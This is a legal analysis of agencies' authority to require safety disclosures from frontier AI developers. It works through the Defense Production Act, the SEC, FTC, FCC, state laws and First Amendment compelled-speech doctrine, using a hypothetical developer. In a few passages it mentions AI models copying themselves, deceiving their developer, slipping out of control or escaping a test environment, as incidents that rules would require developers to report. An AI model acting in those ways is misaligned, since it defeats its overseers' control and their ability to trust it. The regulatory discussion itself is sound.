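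After the change of administration, the SEC voted in March 2025 to stop defending its climate disclosure rules. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind The Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, the SEC then told the Eighth Circuit that it did not intend to reconsider the rules either, and in September 2025 the court kept the case on hold and left it to the agency to rescind, change or defend them. On 29 May 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind them (Haddad, Nikonov and Strumolo, 2026, *Why SEC Climate Rule Rescission Wouldn't End Disclosure*). The rescission was still pending on 10 August, when West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission* reported that a coalition of state officials supported it and that it was estimated to save companies more than $7.9 billion.

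The SEC now describes its own rules as "a dramatic overreach of the Commission's statutory authority". Its chairman, Paul Atkins, wants disclosure duties to avoid "the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior". *NCLA Tells SEC* (2026), by the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represents one of the challengers, goes further. It argues that the rules were an indirect attempt to reduce emissions and had the same defect as Nasdaq's diversity rules.

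The comparison with Nasdaq is only partly convincing. Both sets of rules responded to investors' requests for information outside traditional accounts, and both dealt with politically divisive subjects. But the climate rules rested on the SEC's direct power to require disclosure from companies, while the Nasdaq case concerned a clause about exchange rules. Some of the climate requirements are also more closely linked to investor protection, since a flood that destroys a factory costs shareholders money. The emissions reports are harder to defend on this basis because their value to an investor depends largely on predictions about future regulation and demand.

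The SEC's admission of overreach is not a court ruling and binds nobody in a later case. Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit* reports that investor advocates question whether the reversal is legal. If they sue over a final rescission, a court applying *Loper Bright* would not automatically defer to the SEC's new, narrow reading of the statute, just as it would not have deferred to the broad one. The court might still avoid the question of authority, because the SEC also says that the rules are unsound policy and that their costs outweigh their benefits. The 1979 decision supports an agency that has reasonable policy grounds for declining to require information, though an agency that changes course must explain why.

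### A working test for agency rules

A lawyer advising an agency on a new disclosure rule could draw four questions from these cases:

1. Which provision of the statute does the agency rely on, and what harm did the legislature want to address with it? The agency has to answer when it makes the rule, since a court will not supply a justification afterwards.
2. What evidence connects the information to that harm? In the Fifth Circuit, it is not enough that investors want it.
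3. Does the rule push companies towards a particular standard of conduct? If it does, that standard needs its own connection to the statute, as Nasdaq's duty to explain did.
4. Is the rule so costly, novel or politically contested, or so far from the agency's usual work, that a court will demand clear authorisation?

A requirement to disclose directors' pay is clearly within the 1934 Act. The Act lists pay among the subjects of disclosure, and shareholders have an obvious interest in whether directors are enriching themselves. A requirement to disclose directors' votes for president would exceed the Act, because those votes have no apparent connection to fraud or manipulation. A requirement to disclose greenhouse-gas emissions falls between the two, and whether it is upheld could depend on which appeals court hears the case.

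The test applies only to agencies. State agencies face the same basic limit under their own statutes, although state courts decide for themselves how much deference to give them. If a statute lacks the purpose a rule needs, Congress can add it by legislation. In 2010, Congress ordered the SEC to require reports on minerals from conflict zones. Companies therefore could not argue that Congress had never authorised such a rule, and their most successful argument was that it compelled speech. The disclosure duties in the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws likewise need no purpose in an older statute, because the legislatures wrote them.

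## Which agencies could require safety disclosure from AI developers

Congress has not told any federal agency to collect safety reports from frontier AI developers, so an agency that wants them must rely on a statute written for another purpose. In 2023 the Biden administration relied on the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct and subsidise American industry for national defence. Section 705, codified under the heading *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, entitles the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He may require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison,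 or both. Before using the power, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no responsible agency already has adequate data.

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to collect information about "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register (2024).

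Under the proposal, Marlow would have notified the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the next six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. These had to cover Marlow's training activities, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. The bureau wanted results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. It could also ask for other information about safety, reliability or national security risks. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to report too. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports.

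The rule would have covered most of what the three states now require. Companies would have had to report the results of tests they had run, but the rule did not require them to run any. The states' duty to summarise "any assessment" of internal use has the same gap.

#### The connection to national defence

The Act defines national defence to include military production, homeland security and "any directly related activity". The bureau said it needed the information because manufacturers were already building AI into aircraft, signals equipment and security software, so the government had to know whether suitable models would be available, whether they worked reliably and whether an enemy could disable them. The bureau also said the government had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

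The argument about reliability is the easiest to defend. If the armed forces may depend on a model, its failures in testing are directly relevant to whether industry can supply what they need. A test of whether a model can copy itself is less directly relevant. The bureau argued that such results would show whether the government needed to invest in defences, but the same argument could justify asking about almost any dangerous technology. The words "homeland security" strengthen the government's case here, because a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon threatens homeland security.

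A challenger could also cite the order's title, which promised "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, as evidence that the real aim was general safety regulation. But the proposed rule set no safety standard. Marlow could have reported alarming results and still released the model, so the rule counted as disclosure under the distinction the D.C. Circuit drew in *Business Roundtable*.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reports that Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry groups doubted that the order was lawful. They argued that the Act concerns production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The memo finds both arguments legally dubious but gives more weight to the history of section 705. The bureau had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of particular industries, and had last surveyed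 AI in 1994, so an indefinite duty to report was unusual. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business.

Bush's objection is weaker now, because in 2003 Congress added a sentence to section 705 confirming that it covers "industry studies" of the country's ability to support national defence. A challenger could still argue that the proposed reports are not a study, since a study normally ends and the reports would not. The government could answer that the section separately allows it to "require such reports" as it needs. The government probably had the better argument on the text, though a court concerned about the major questions doctrine might have wanted clearer wording to authorise a permanent system of AI oversight.

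#### Revocation and renewal

No court decided the matter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), while Commerce's rule was still a proposal. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing agencies to find actions under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy and to suspend, revise or rescind them, or propose doing so (Federal Register, 2025). Neither step changed section 705, so a president could again order Commerce to collect the reports without asking Congress, provided the Act was in force.

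That condition matters because Congress renews most of the Act for limited periods. It lapsed in October and November 2025 (Taxpayers for Common Sense), and Congress later extended it from 30 January to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A draft of the next stopgap funding law moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026), and ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* confirms that the bill extended the Act. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, going by the dates in GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. He used the Act on 22 October to support oil production and refining (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*).

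The Act is still in force in early December 2026, but only just. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicts that Congress will pass full-year funding, another stopgap or a mixture of the two, any of which could extend the Act again. A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would extend it to September 2031 and give public health events more emphasis in the definition of national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That change could strengthen the case for asking about biological risks. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

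It is unclear whether the power to demand information would expire with the Act. Section 705 gives the president that power while the Act is in effect and for "two years thereafter", but the Code also lists section 705 among the provisions that expire. Marlow would argue that an expired section cannot extend itself. The government would reply that this reading gives the two-year period no effect.

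Even under a valid rule, if Marlow asked for confidential treatment, officials could not publish its answers unless the president determined that secrecy was contrary to the interest of national defence. Section 705 can therefore help the government learn about dangerous capabilities, but it is of little use for informing customers, investors or rival developers.

### The Securities and Exchange Commission

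The SEC can require companies to publish information, but for investors' benefit. It can require what is "necessary or appropriate", and it uses this power mainly to require information that is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Listed companies must already describe the material factors that make investing in them risky. Alphabet and Meta, which both develop large models, file annual reports under these rules.

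While Marlow remains private and has few shareholders, it files no such reports. It still can't legally lie to people who buy its shares, because the SEC's main anti-fraud rule also covers private sales. If Marlow lists on an exchange, it must publish a prospectus and then annual and quarterly reports, and investors can sue over material misstatements in them. A statement in its safety framework, previously only a promise to the public, could become evidence in a securities case if the prospectus repeated it and the company knew it was false.

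Suppose Marlow's tests suggest a small chance that its model could help someone cause an epidemic. The Supreme Court told courts in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) to decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its magnitude. An event that could bankrupt Marlow might therefore be material even if it is unlikely. But magnitude here means the effect on the company. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, whereas an epidemic could kill people with no stake in Marlow, so a disclosure system built on investors' losses will undervalue this kind of harm.

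A safety rule within these limits might resemble the SEC's cybersecurity rule of July 2023. A listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it may not unreasonably delay that decision. The US attorney general can allow more time if immediate publication would endanger national security or public safety. Each year the company must also describe its processes, "if any", for managing material cybersecurity risks. The words "if any" mean that the rule does not require a company to have such processes, although few would want to tell investors that they have none.

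An equivalent AI rule would require listed developers to report material safety incidents and describe how they manage material risks from their models. Even the Fifth Circuit majority in the Nasdaq case might accept it, since Congress gave the SEC direct power over companies' reports and the materiality condition limits disclosure to information that matters to investors. A rule requiring every developer to publish the results of testing its models for biological-weapons risks, whether or not they mattered to investors, would be much harder to defend.

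The SEC has shown little interest in writing such a rule. Its AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated claims. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance on how companies should disclose AI's effects on their business, but Chairman Paul Atkins preferred to rely on the existing materiality rules.

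### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can demand information from companies whether or not they are publicly listed. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows it to order them to file "annual or special" reports or "answers in writing to specific questions" about their business, conduct, practices and management, even if it does not suspect a violation. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC demand for reports and wrote that an agency might investigate out of nothing more than "official curiosity". The demand must still fall within the agency's authority, be reasonably definite and seek relevant information.

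The FTC has already used this power on AI developers. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to report on their investments and partnerships. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, particularly for harm to children. The FTC could ask Marlow similar safety questions about cyberattacks.

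The questions would have to relate to something the FTC can regulate, which for safety usually means "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". They are easier to tie to deception than to unfairness. If Marlow tells customers that outside experts test every model, the FTC can ask for the test reports and sue if the claim is false. In November 2024 it brought a deception case against Evolv, which sold AI-based security scanners to schools. The agency alleged that Evolv had misled buyers about how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects.

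When a developer promises little about safety, the FTC has fewer claims to challenge as deceptive. The agency could argue that releasing a dangerous model is unfair even without a false claim, but it would have to show a likely substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. The victims of a catastrophe might not be the developer's customers. The FTC also cannot easily create a permanent duty to publish safety information. To issue a general rule, it would need evidence that an unfair or deceptive practice is prevalent, and it would have to follow a slow procedure set by Congress. Orders under section 6(b) are quicker, but developers send their answers to the FTC, which may publish its findings but must protect trade secrets.

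The Institute for Law & AI counts the FTC's consumer protection powers among the more promising existing tools for overseeing frontier models. That seems right for checking what companies have said, but the agency's willingness to use these powers varies with its leadership. In 2024 the FTC obtained an order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, and in December 2025 it set the order aside, citing the administration's AI policy.

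### The Federal Communications Commission

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is a less obvious candidate. Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws told the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws. The chairman was to do so within 90 days after the Commerce Department published a list of burdensome state laws. The order could not give the FCC any new powers.

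Congress created the FCC to regulate "interstate and foreign commerce in communication by wire and radio". The FCC's express power to demand information about a company's management covers carriers, such as telephone companies. Marlow sends its model's answers over the internet but does not carry other people's messages, and nearly everything that matters for safety happens on its computers before it sends an answer.

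The FCC lost a comparable case in 2005, *American Library Association v. FCC*. It had ordered manufacturers to build copy protection into digital television receivers, and the D.C. Circuit held that its general authority did not cover what a receiver does after a broadcast has arrived. That authority therefore seems unlikely to cover the training of an AI model. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit also held that the FCC could not regulate internet providers as common carriers, even though those companies are much closer to its traditional work than AI developers are.

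This weakness also affects the attempt to override state laws. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC cannot displace state regulation where it has no authority to regulate. An FCC standard for AI models would probably fail the first step of the connection test, because no provision of the Communications Act addresses the harm. The major questions doctrine would give a court another reason to reject the standard.

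### State agencies under the new laws

New York's new office inside the Department of Financial Services is in a much better position to require disclosure, because the RAISE Act lets it make rules on this subject and consider further reporting or publication requirements. But state courts also limit how much policy an agency can make under a broad grant of authority, and the leading New York case is *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987).

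The state's Public Health Council had banned smoking in many indoor places. Its statute let it deal with matters affecting public health, which smoking clearly does. New York's highest court nevertheless struck down the rules, for four reasons:

- The council had balanced health against economic and social interests by its own lights, for example by exempting bars.
- It had written a complete policy on a clean slate, where an agency normally fills in the details of a policy that the legislature has chosen.
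- The legislature had considered many smoking bills and failed to agree on one.
- The rules had required no special expertise in public health.

Later courts have weighed these considerations together. In *LeadingAge New York v. Shah* (2018), the same court upheld limits on how much state money health-care providers could spend on executives' pay, because the legislature had directed the agency to see that providers used state funds well. It struck down a further limit that covered pay from other sources, because the agency had moved from protecting public money to setting a general policy on executive pay.

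A rule requiring Marlow to give more detail in its incident reports would probably be upheld under these cases, because the legislature has already chosen to require incident reporting and deciding what officials need to know about a model's failure takes technical knowledge. A rule requiring Marlow to report thefts of model weights that injure nobody would be harder to defend. The office could rely on its power over further reporting, but Marlow would answer that the legislature deliberately counted thefts as critical safety incidents only when they cause death or injury.

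A rule requiring audits would be highly vulnerable to legal challenge. Lawmakers dropped third-party audits from the RAISE Act during final negotiations, so the office would be adopting by regulation a requirement the legislature had considered and left out. It would also be imposing a conduct duty under a power that refers to reporting and publication.

California gave its agency less discretion. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal reporting rules in place of the state's, but gives it no general power to add topics to the frontier AI framework or new kinds of incident to the list. The Department of Technology recommends each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but the legislature has to make the change. *Boreali* does not bind California's courts, but they have their own rule that a regulation must stay within the authority the legislature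 conferred. They would settle most disputes over SB 53 by applying its narrow wording.

### Bills that would supply a mandate

Two federal bills proposed giving an agency express power over AI disclosure, but Congress had enacted neither by October 2026. Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in December 2023. It would have directed the FTC to set standards for what developers must publish about their models, including training data, limitations and performance in evaluations. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

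The FRONTIER Act is closer to the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four cosponsors on 23 July 2026. Every company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and produce transparency reports. Larger developers, measured by revenue and spending on AI development, would also have to publish a safety framework, register and undergo an annual independent audit. The very largest, probably about five companies, would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously.

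Under the state laws, a model deceiving its developer is the only critical safety incident that can occur before anyone is harmed. The bill would also require Marlow to report unauthorised access to its weights or a loss of control over its model, even if nobody was hurt. Marlow would send the reports to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, whose office would have no subpoena power. In this respect, the bill is weaker than the Defense Production Act.

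The FRONTIER Act would also regulate conduct. If the secretary of commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk, he could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days, and then for 90 days at a time if he made new findings. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that in June 2026 the administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and requested a delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The group, which campaigns for stronger regulation, calls this de facto licensing. The Act would subject such decisions to a written standard and an expedited hearing, where the government would have to prove its case.

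A statute that expressly authorised safety disclosure would settle much of what agencies now have to argue. Commerce would not need to explain how a test for self-replication helps the defence industry, because Congress would have named catastrophic risk as the harm and reporting as one way to address it. A challenger could hardly argue that the subject was too important to regulate without clear authorisation, because the statute would provide that authorisation. Cost would still matter when Commerce wrote detailed rules, because a court could review its reasoning, but the power to require disclosure would not depend on a generous reading of "national defence" or "public interest".

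The bill would override state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting for frontier developers, which make up most of the California, New York and Illinois laws. No clause makes that override conditional on the federal duties remaining in force, so if a court struck down those duties under the First Amendment, the states might still be unable to enforce their own. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a weak federal law should displace no state law, and that even a strong one should displace only state rules on the functions Congress expressly takes over.

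Commerce could still exceed its mandate. The bill specifies only a few items for an incident report and leaves the rest to regulation, so Commerce could probably require Marlow to explain how a model escaped from its test environment. If Commerce used that provision to set minimum security standards for test environments, Marlow could raise the objection that defeated the SEC's voting-rights rule in 1990.

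## When a required disclosure counts as protected speech

A clear mandate from Congress or a state legislature would not stop Marlow from arguing that a safety report forces it to speak.

The Supreme Court extended the First Amendment from censorship to forced statements in 1943, when it held that West Virginia could not make schoolchildren salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), it sided with a New Hampshire man who had covered up the motto "Live Free or Die" on his licence plates, and recognised a "right to refrain from speaking at all".

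Those cases protected people's beliefs, but the right not to speak also covers statements of fact. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court considered a North Carolina law that required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors, before asking for money, what share of their collections over the previous 12 months had reached the charities. The Court struck the rule down even though the share was a matter of record, because a state that chooses which facts a speaker must mention changes the content of the speech. If the percentage is unflattering, the listener may also refuse before the fundraiser can make the appeal.

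Companies also have the right not to be forced to speak, and they keep it even when the disclosure is confidential. In 2021 the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors, although the state had promised not to publish them. That case concerned freedom of association, but courts have since cited it when companies object to filing confidential reports.

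Companies routinely file tax returns and accounts without a constitutional dispute. Some duties to disclose are exempt from First Amendment challenge because they are incidental to a rule about conduct. In 2006 the Supreme Court upheld a law under which universities could lose federal money unless they gave military recruiters the same access as other employers, even though a law school might have to send emails on the recruiters' behalf. The Court has also listed the exchange of information about securities among the communications that government may regulate without violating the First Amendment, but it has never explained how far that power extends. A rule outside finance whose main effect is to make a company write something qualifies for neither exemption.

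### From strict scrutiny down to *Zauderer*

A law that tells someone what to say regulates speech by its content, so a court normally begins with strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and it must use a less restrictive alternative if one would work. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past donations had gone to charity, because the state could have published the fundraisers' financial filings itself and prosecuted those who lied to donors.

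Courts apply a less demanding test to commercial speech. The clearest example is speech that only proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement with a price. In closer cases, courts use three factors from *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983): whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. A court can find speech commercial even if one factor is missing.

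For most commercial speech, the test is intermediate scrutiny, which comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). New York's utility regulator had banned electric companies from advertising that promoted the use of electricity. The Court went through four steps:

1. Does the speech concern lawful activity, and is it free of deception? If not, it has no protection. The utility's advertisements passed.
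2. Is the government's interest substantial? Saving energy was.
3. Does the rule directly advance that interest? It did, since advertising raises demand.
4. Is the rule no more extensive than necessary? The ban failed here, because it also stopped the utility from promoting devices that save energy.

In later cases the Court relaxed the fourth step, so the government now needs a reasonable fit, not the least restrictive rule possible.

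*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) created a still easier test for some compelled statements. Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might owe court costs, and Ohio reprimanded him for the omission. The Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline, reasoning that an advertiser's interest in withholding a fact is "minimal" because readers benefit from having it. Under this test, the government may require a commercial speaker to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it offers. The requirement must be reasonably related to the government's interest and must not be unjustified or so burdensome that it discourages the speaker from speaking.

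Courts disagree about how the two commercial speech tests fit together. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that some courts use *Zauderer* for compelled statements and *Central Hudson* for restrictions, while others treat *Zauderer* as an exception to *Central Hudson* and return to *Central Hudson* when a disclosure does not qualify.

### One warning label under each test

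Suppose a state requires Marlow to show the line "This chatbot can give false medical advice" at the top of every conversation. Marlow accepts that the line is true but thinks it will drive customers away.

Under *Zauderer*, the state should win. The line is a factual statement about Marlow's own product, addressed to its users. It is reasonably related to protecting them from bad advice, and it takes up little space. The state does not have to prove that anyone will act differently after reading it.

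Under *Central Hudson*, the state has to show that the warning works. If its only evidence is a trial in which users who saw the warning followed as much bad advice as those who didn't, the rule fails at the third step. With better evidence, the rule would reach the fourth step, where Marlow could argue that it is too broad because it requires a medical warning even for someone who wants a cake recipe. A rule limited to medical conversations might survive, but a court could uphold this one or strike it down.

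Under strict scrutiny, the state would almost certainly lose. Preventing deaths from bad advice may well be a compelling interest, but the state would have to show that it could not achieve this through alternatives such as running its own information campaign or punishing developers who market a chatbot as a doctor.

Litigation over cigarette warnings illustrates the difference between the *Central Hudson* and *Zauderer* tests. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit applied *Central Hudson* and struck down the Food and Drug Administration's nine graphic warnings for lack of evidence that they would reduce smoking. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit upheld a redesigned set under *Zauderer*, which did not require the agency to prove that the warnings would reduce smoking. The new images were also more closely tied to specific medical facts, so the choice of test does not fully explain the different outcomes.

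### Must the disclosure correct a deception?

The Court in *Zauderer* approved a disclosure that kept an advertisement from misleading people, and it described the state's interest as "preventing deception of consumers". Companies have since argued that the lenient test applies only to that interest, and that a state must satisfy a harder test if it wants a company to publish facts for another purpose, such as public health.

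A D.C. Circuit panel accepted this argument in April 2014, in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*. The case concerned reports that Congress had ordered in 2010 because armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo were financing themselves through trade in tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Under the SEC's rule, manufacturers that could not trace these metals to a source that did not fund the groups had to state, in a report to the SEC and on their websites, which products had not been "found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The panel applied *Central Hudson* because the rule was meant to help end a war rather than to correct misleading advertising. It struck down the required statement because the SEC had not shown why it could not compile its own list of products or let companies choose their own words.

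Three months later, the full court rejected the panel's view of *Zauderer* in *American Meat Institute v. US Department of Agriculture*. Federal rules required meat labels to state where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Nobody claimed that unlabelled meat deceived shoppers. The court held that *Zauderer* also covers interests other than preventing deception, because the speaker's reason for withholding an undisputed fact is equally weak whatever the government's purpose. It found the government's interest sufficient because country-of-origin labels had a long history, shoppers wanted the information, and it could be useful in an outbreak of food poisoning.

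The conflict minerals panel reheard the case and in August 2015 reached the same result by two votes to one. This time it held that *Zauderer* applies only to advertising and labels at the point of sale, and so not to an SEC report. The rest of the rule stayed in force, so companies still had to investigate their suppliers and file reports.

Other courts have not accepted that limit. In October 2023 the Fifth Circuit applied *Zauderer* to an SEC rule that required listed companies to explain why they were buying back their own shares, even though the explanations would have appeared in securities filings. The court upheld the requirement under the First Amendment but ruled against the SEC on administrative grounds, because the agency had not properly answered comments or supported its claims about the rule's benefits. The court gave the SEC 30 days to fix the rule and vacated it that December.

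The narrow reading has some basis in precedent. The Supreme Court has upheld disclosures under *Zauderer* only where they prevented deception, and without that limit a legislature could make companies use their packaging to promote almost any cause it can express in facts. But the reasoning in *Zauderer* depends on how little a speaker loses by stating a fact, and Marlow loses no more by stating a fact about safety than by stating one about price. The requirements that the fact be uncontroversial and the burden modest also restrain a legislature. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the narrow reading as a minority position. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that the Supreme Court declined to revisit the doctrine in the cigarette litigation.

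The question remains open, and a judge can avoid it by applying *Central Hudson*, as a federal district judge did in March 2026 in xAI's challenge to a California law on training data. Under the narrow reading, states would usually need evidence to justify requiring safety reports, because these reports seldom correct an advertisement.

### What makes a fact controversial

In the conflict minerals case, the companies objected more to the phrase "conflict free" than to the facts about their suppliers. The D.C. Circuit panel thought this wording made a company confess that its products were morally tainted, even if its only link to an armed group was a distant supplier. On this approach, an accurate statement can still be controversial because its wording implies a judgment.

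The Supreme Court gave more weight to the subject of the disclosure in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held 5–4 that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

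California also required unlicensed centres to disclose that they had no licence. The Court struck this down even assuming that *Zauderer* applied, because the state had identified only a hypothetical problem and the centres might have had to print a 29-word notice in up to 13 languages in every advertisement. But the Court said it was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible" or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

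Lower courts then had to decide whether any link to a controversial subject took a disclosure outside *Zauderer*. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that it did not. Berkeley required phone shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allowed. The court found the statements true and upheld the notice under *Zauderer*, because it did not make shops take sides in "a heated political controversy". A dissenting judge thought customers would take the notice to mean that phones were dangerous, which federal regulators had not found.

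Four years later, another Ninth Circuit panel extended the idea of controversy to scientific disputes. California requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that it lists as causing cancer. It listed glyphosate, a weedkiller, after the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic. The US Environmental Protection Agency and several foreign regulators disagreed. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the panel voted two to one to block the warning. California had proposed a version that mentioned the disagreement, but the majority thought readers would still conclude that glyphosate was dangerous. The warning failed the *Central Hudson* test, partly because the state could publicise its opinion without making sellers convey it.

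A statement may be controversial because experts dispute it, because its wording contains a moral judgment, or because it makes the speaker take part in a political argument. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit combined two of these ideas when it reviewed health warnings that Texas required on pornography sites. It asked whether the statement's truth was disputed in good faith and whether the statement was integral to a live political or moral issue.

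A broad definition protects companies from having to endorse officials' opinions, but it also lets an industry avoid a warning by funding enough research to prolong a dispute. The glyphosate majority's approach also makes it hardest for a state to require a warning when a hazard is new and the evidence is incomplete, which is when a warning may be most useful. But under a narrow definition, a state could attach misleading warnings to harmless products as long as each sentence was literally true.

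Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may in practice be more suspicious of a disclosure that portrays a product as harmful than of one that only explains how it works, though they acknowledge that this is not a formal rule. This pattern fits the glyphosate case, but not the phone notice or the cigarette warnings.

Suppose Marlow has to publish its model's score on a named biology test. The score is a fact, even if experts disagree about its significance. If Marlow instead has to state that the model "could help someone start an epidemic", experts disagree about the statement itself, and the glyphosate decision becomes a serious obstacle to the requirement.

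### Reports on content moderation

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit decided two cases about reports that companies had to write about their own products and policies. It held that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. The glyphosate panel had instead found the disclosure in its case too controversial for *Zauderer* and applied *Central Hudson*.

The Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned AB 587, a California law for social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Twice a year, each company had to send the attorney general its terms of service and describe how it enforced them. It also had to state whether those terms defined six categories of content, including hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference, and provide any definitions. For each category, it had to describe its policies and report how many posts it had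 flagged, what it had done about them and how many people had seen them. The maximum penalty was $15,000 per violation per day.

The district court treated the required reports as factual accounts of existing policies and declined to block the law. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision for the parts tied to the six categories. It accepted that commercial speech extends beyond advertisements to contract negotiations and product warnings, but reasoned that those communicate the terms of an actual or potential transaction. A report on whether and how a company defines hate speech, in the court's view, expresses an opinion about what those terms should be. The court also found that the reports were not advertisements and that the companies had no economic reason to write them.

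California replied that the law was only a transparency measure. The judges asked, "transparency into what?" They wrote that a company's rules might be commercial speech, but its opinions about those rules and its reasons for them were a different kind of speech. A company without a policy could report that it had none, but the judges did not find this decisive. They also rejected a test based on whether customers would find the information useful, since some customers would also like to know how a company's managers vote.

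California did not argue that the provisions could survive strict scrutiny. The judges described two less restrictive alternatives: a company could disclose whether it moderated certain categories without defining them, or it could publish a sample of removed posts without giving reasons. They said they were not promising that either would be constitutional. They also left open whether the state could demand the text of the terms of service, a description of changes to them, and an account of their enforcement that did not refer to the six categories. X's appeal did not cover a separate duty to post its terms publicly. In February 2025 California settled and agreed not to enforce the blocked provisions.

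Eric Goldman's blog post *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) observes that the Ninth Circuit took a different path from the Supreme Court, which he sees as increasingly treating all compelled corporate speech as commercial. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning also gives controversy more weight than before. In the glyphosate case, a controversial statement lost the benefit of *Zauderer* but remained commercial speech, so the state could still try to justify it under *Central Hudson*. In *X Corp.*, the court held that the reports were not commercial speech, partly because their topics were "intensely debated and politically fraught."

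The Ninth Circuit's decision is also hard to reconcile with the share buyback case, where the Fifth Circuit treated a company's reasons for its own decisions as factual. The cases may differ because buybacks are financial transactions, while a company that defines hate speech is deciding which opinions to publish. That distinction would help California defend a requirement that developers explain their safety decisions. But the Ninth Circuit also objected to the very act of making companies state opinions and reasons, and a developer could rely on that part of the ruling even when the subject is safety.

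### Assessments of risk to children

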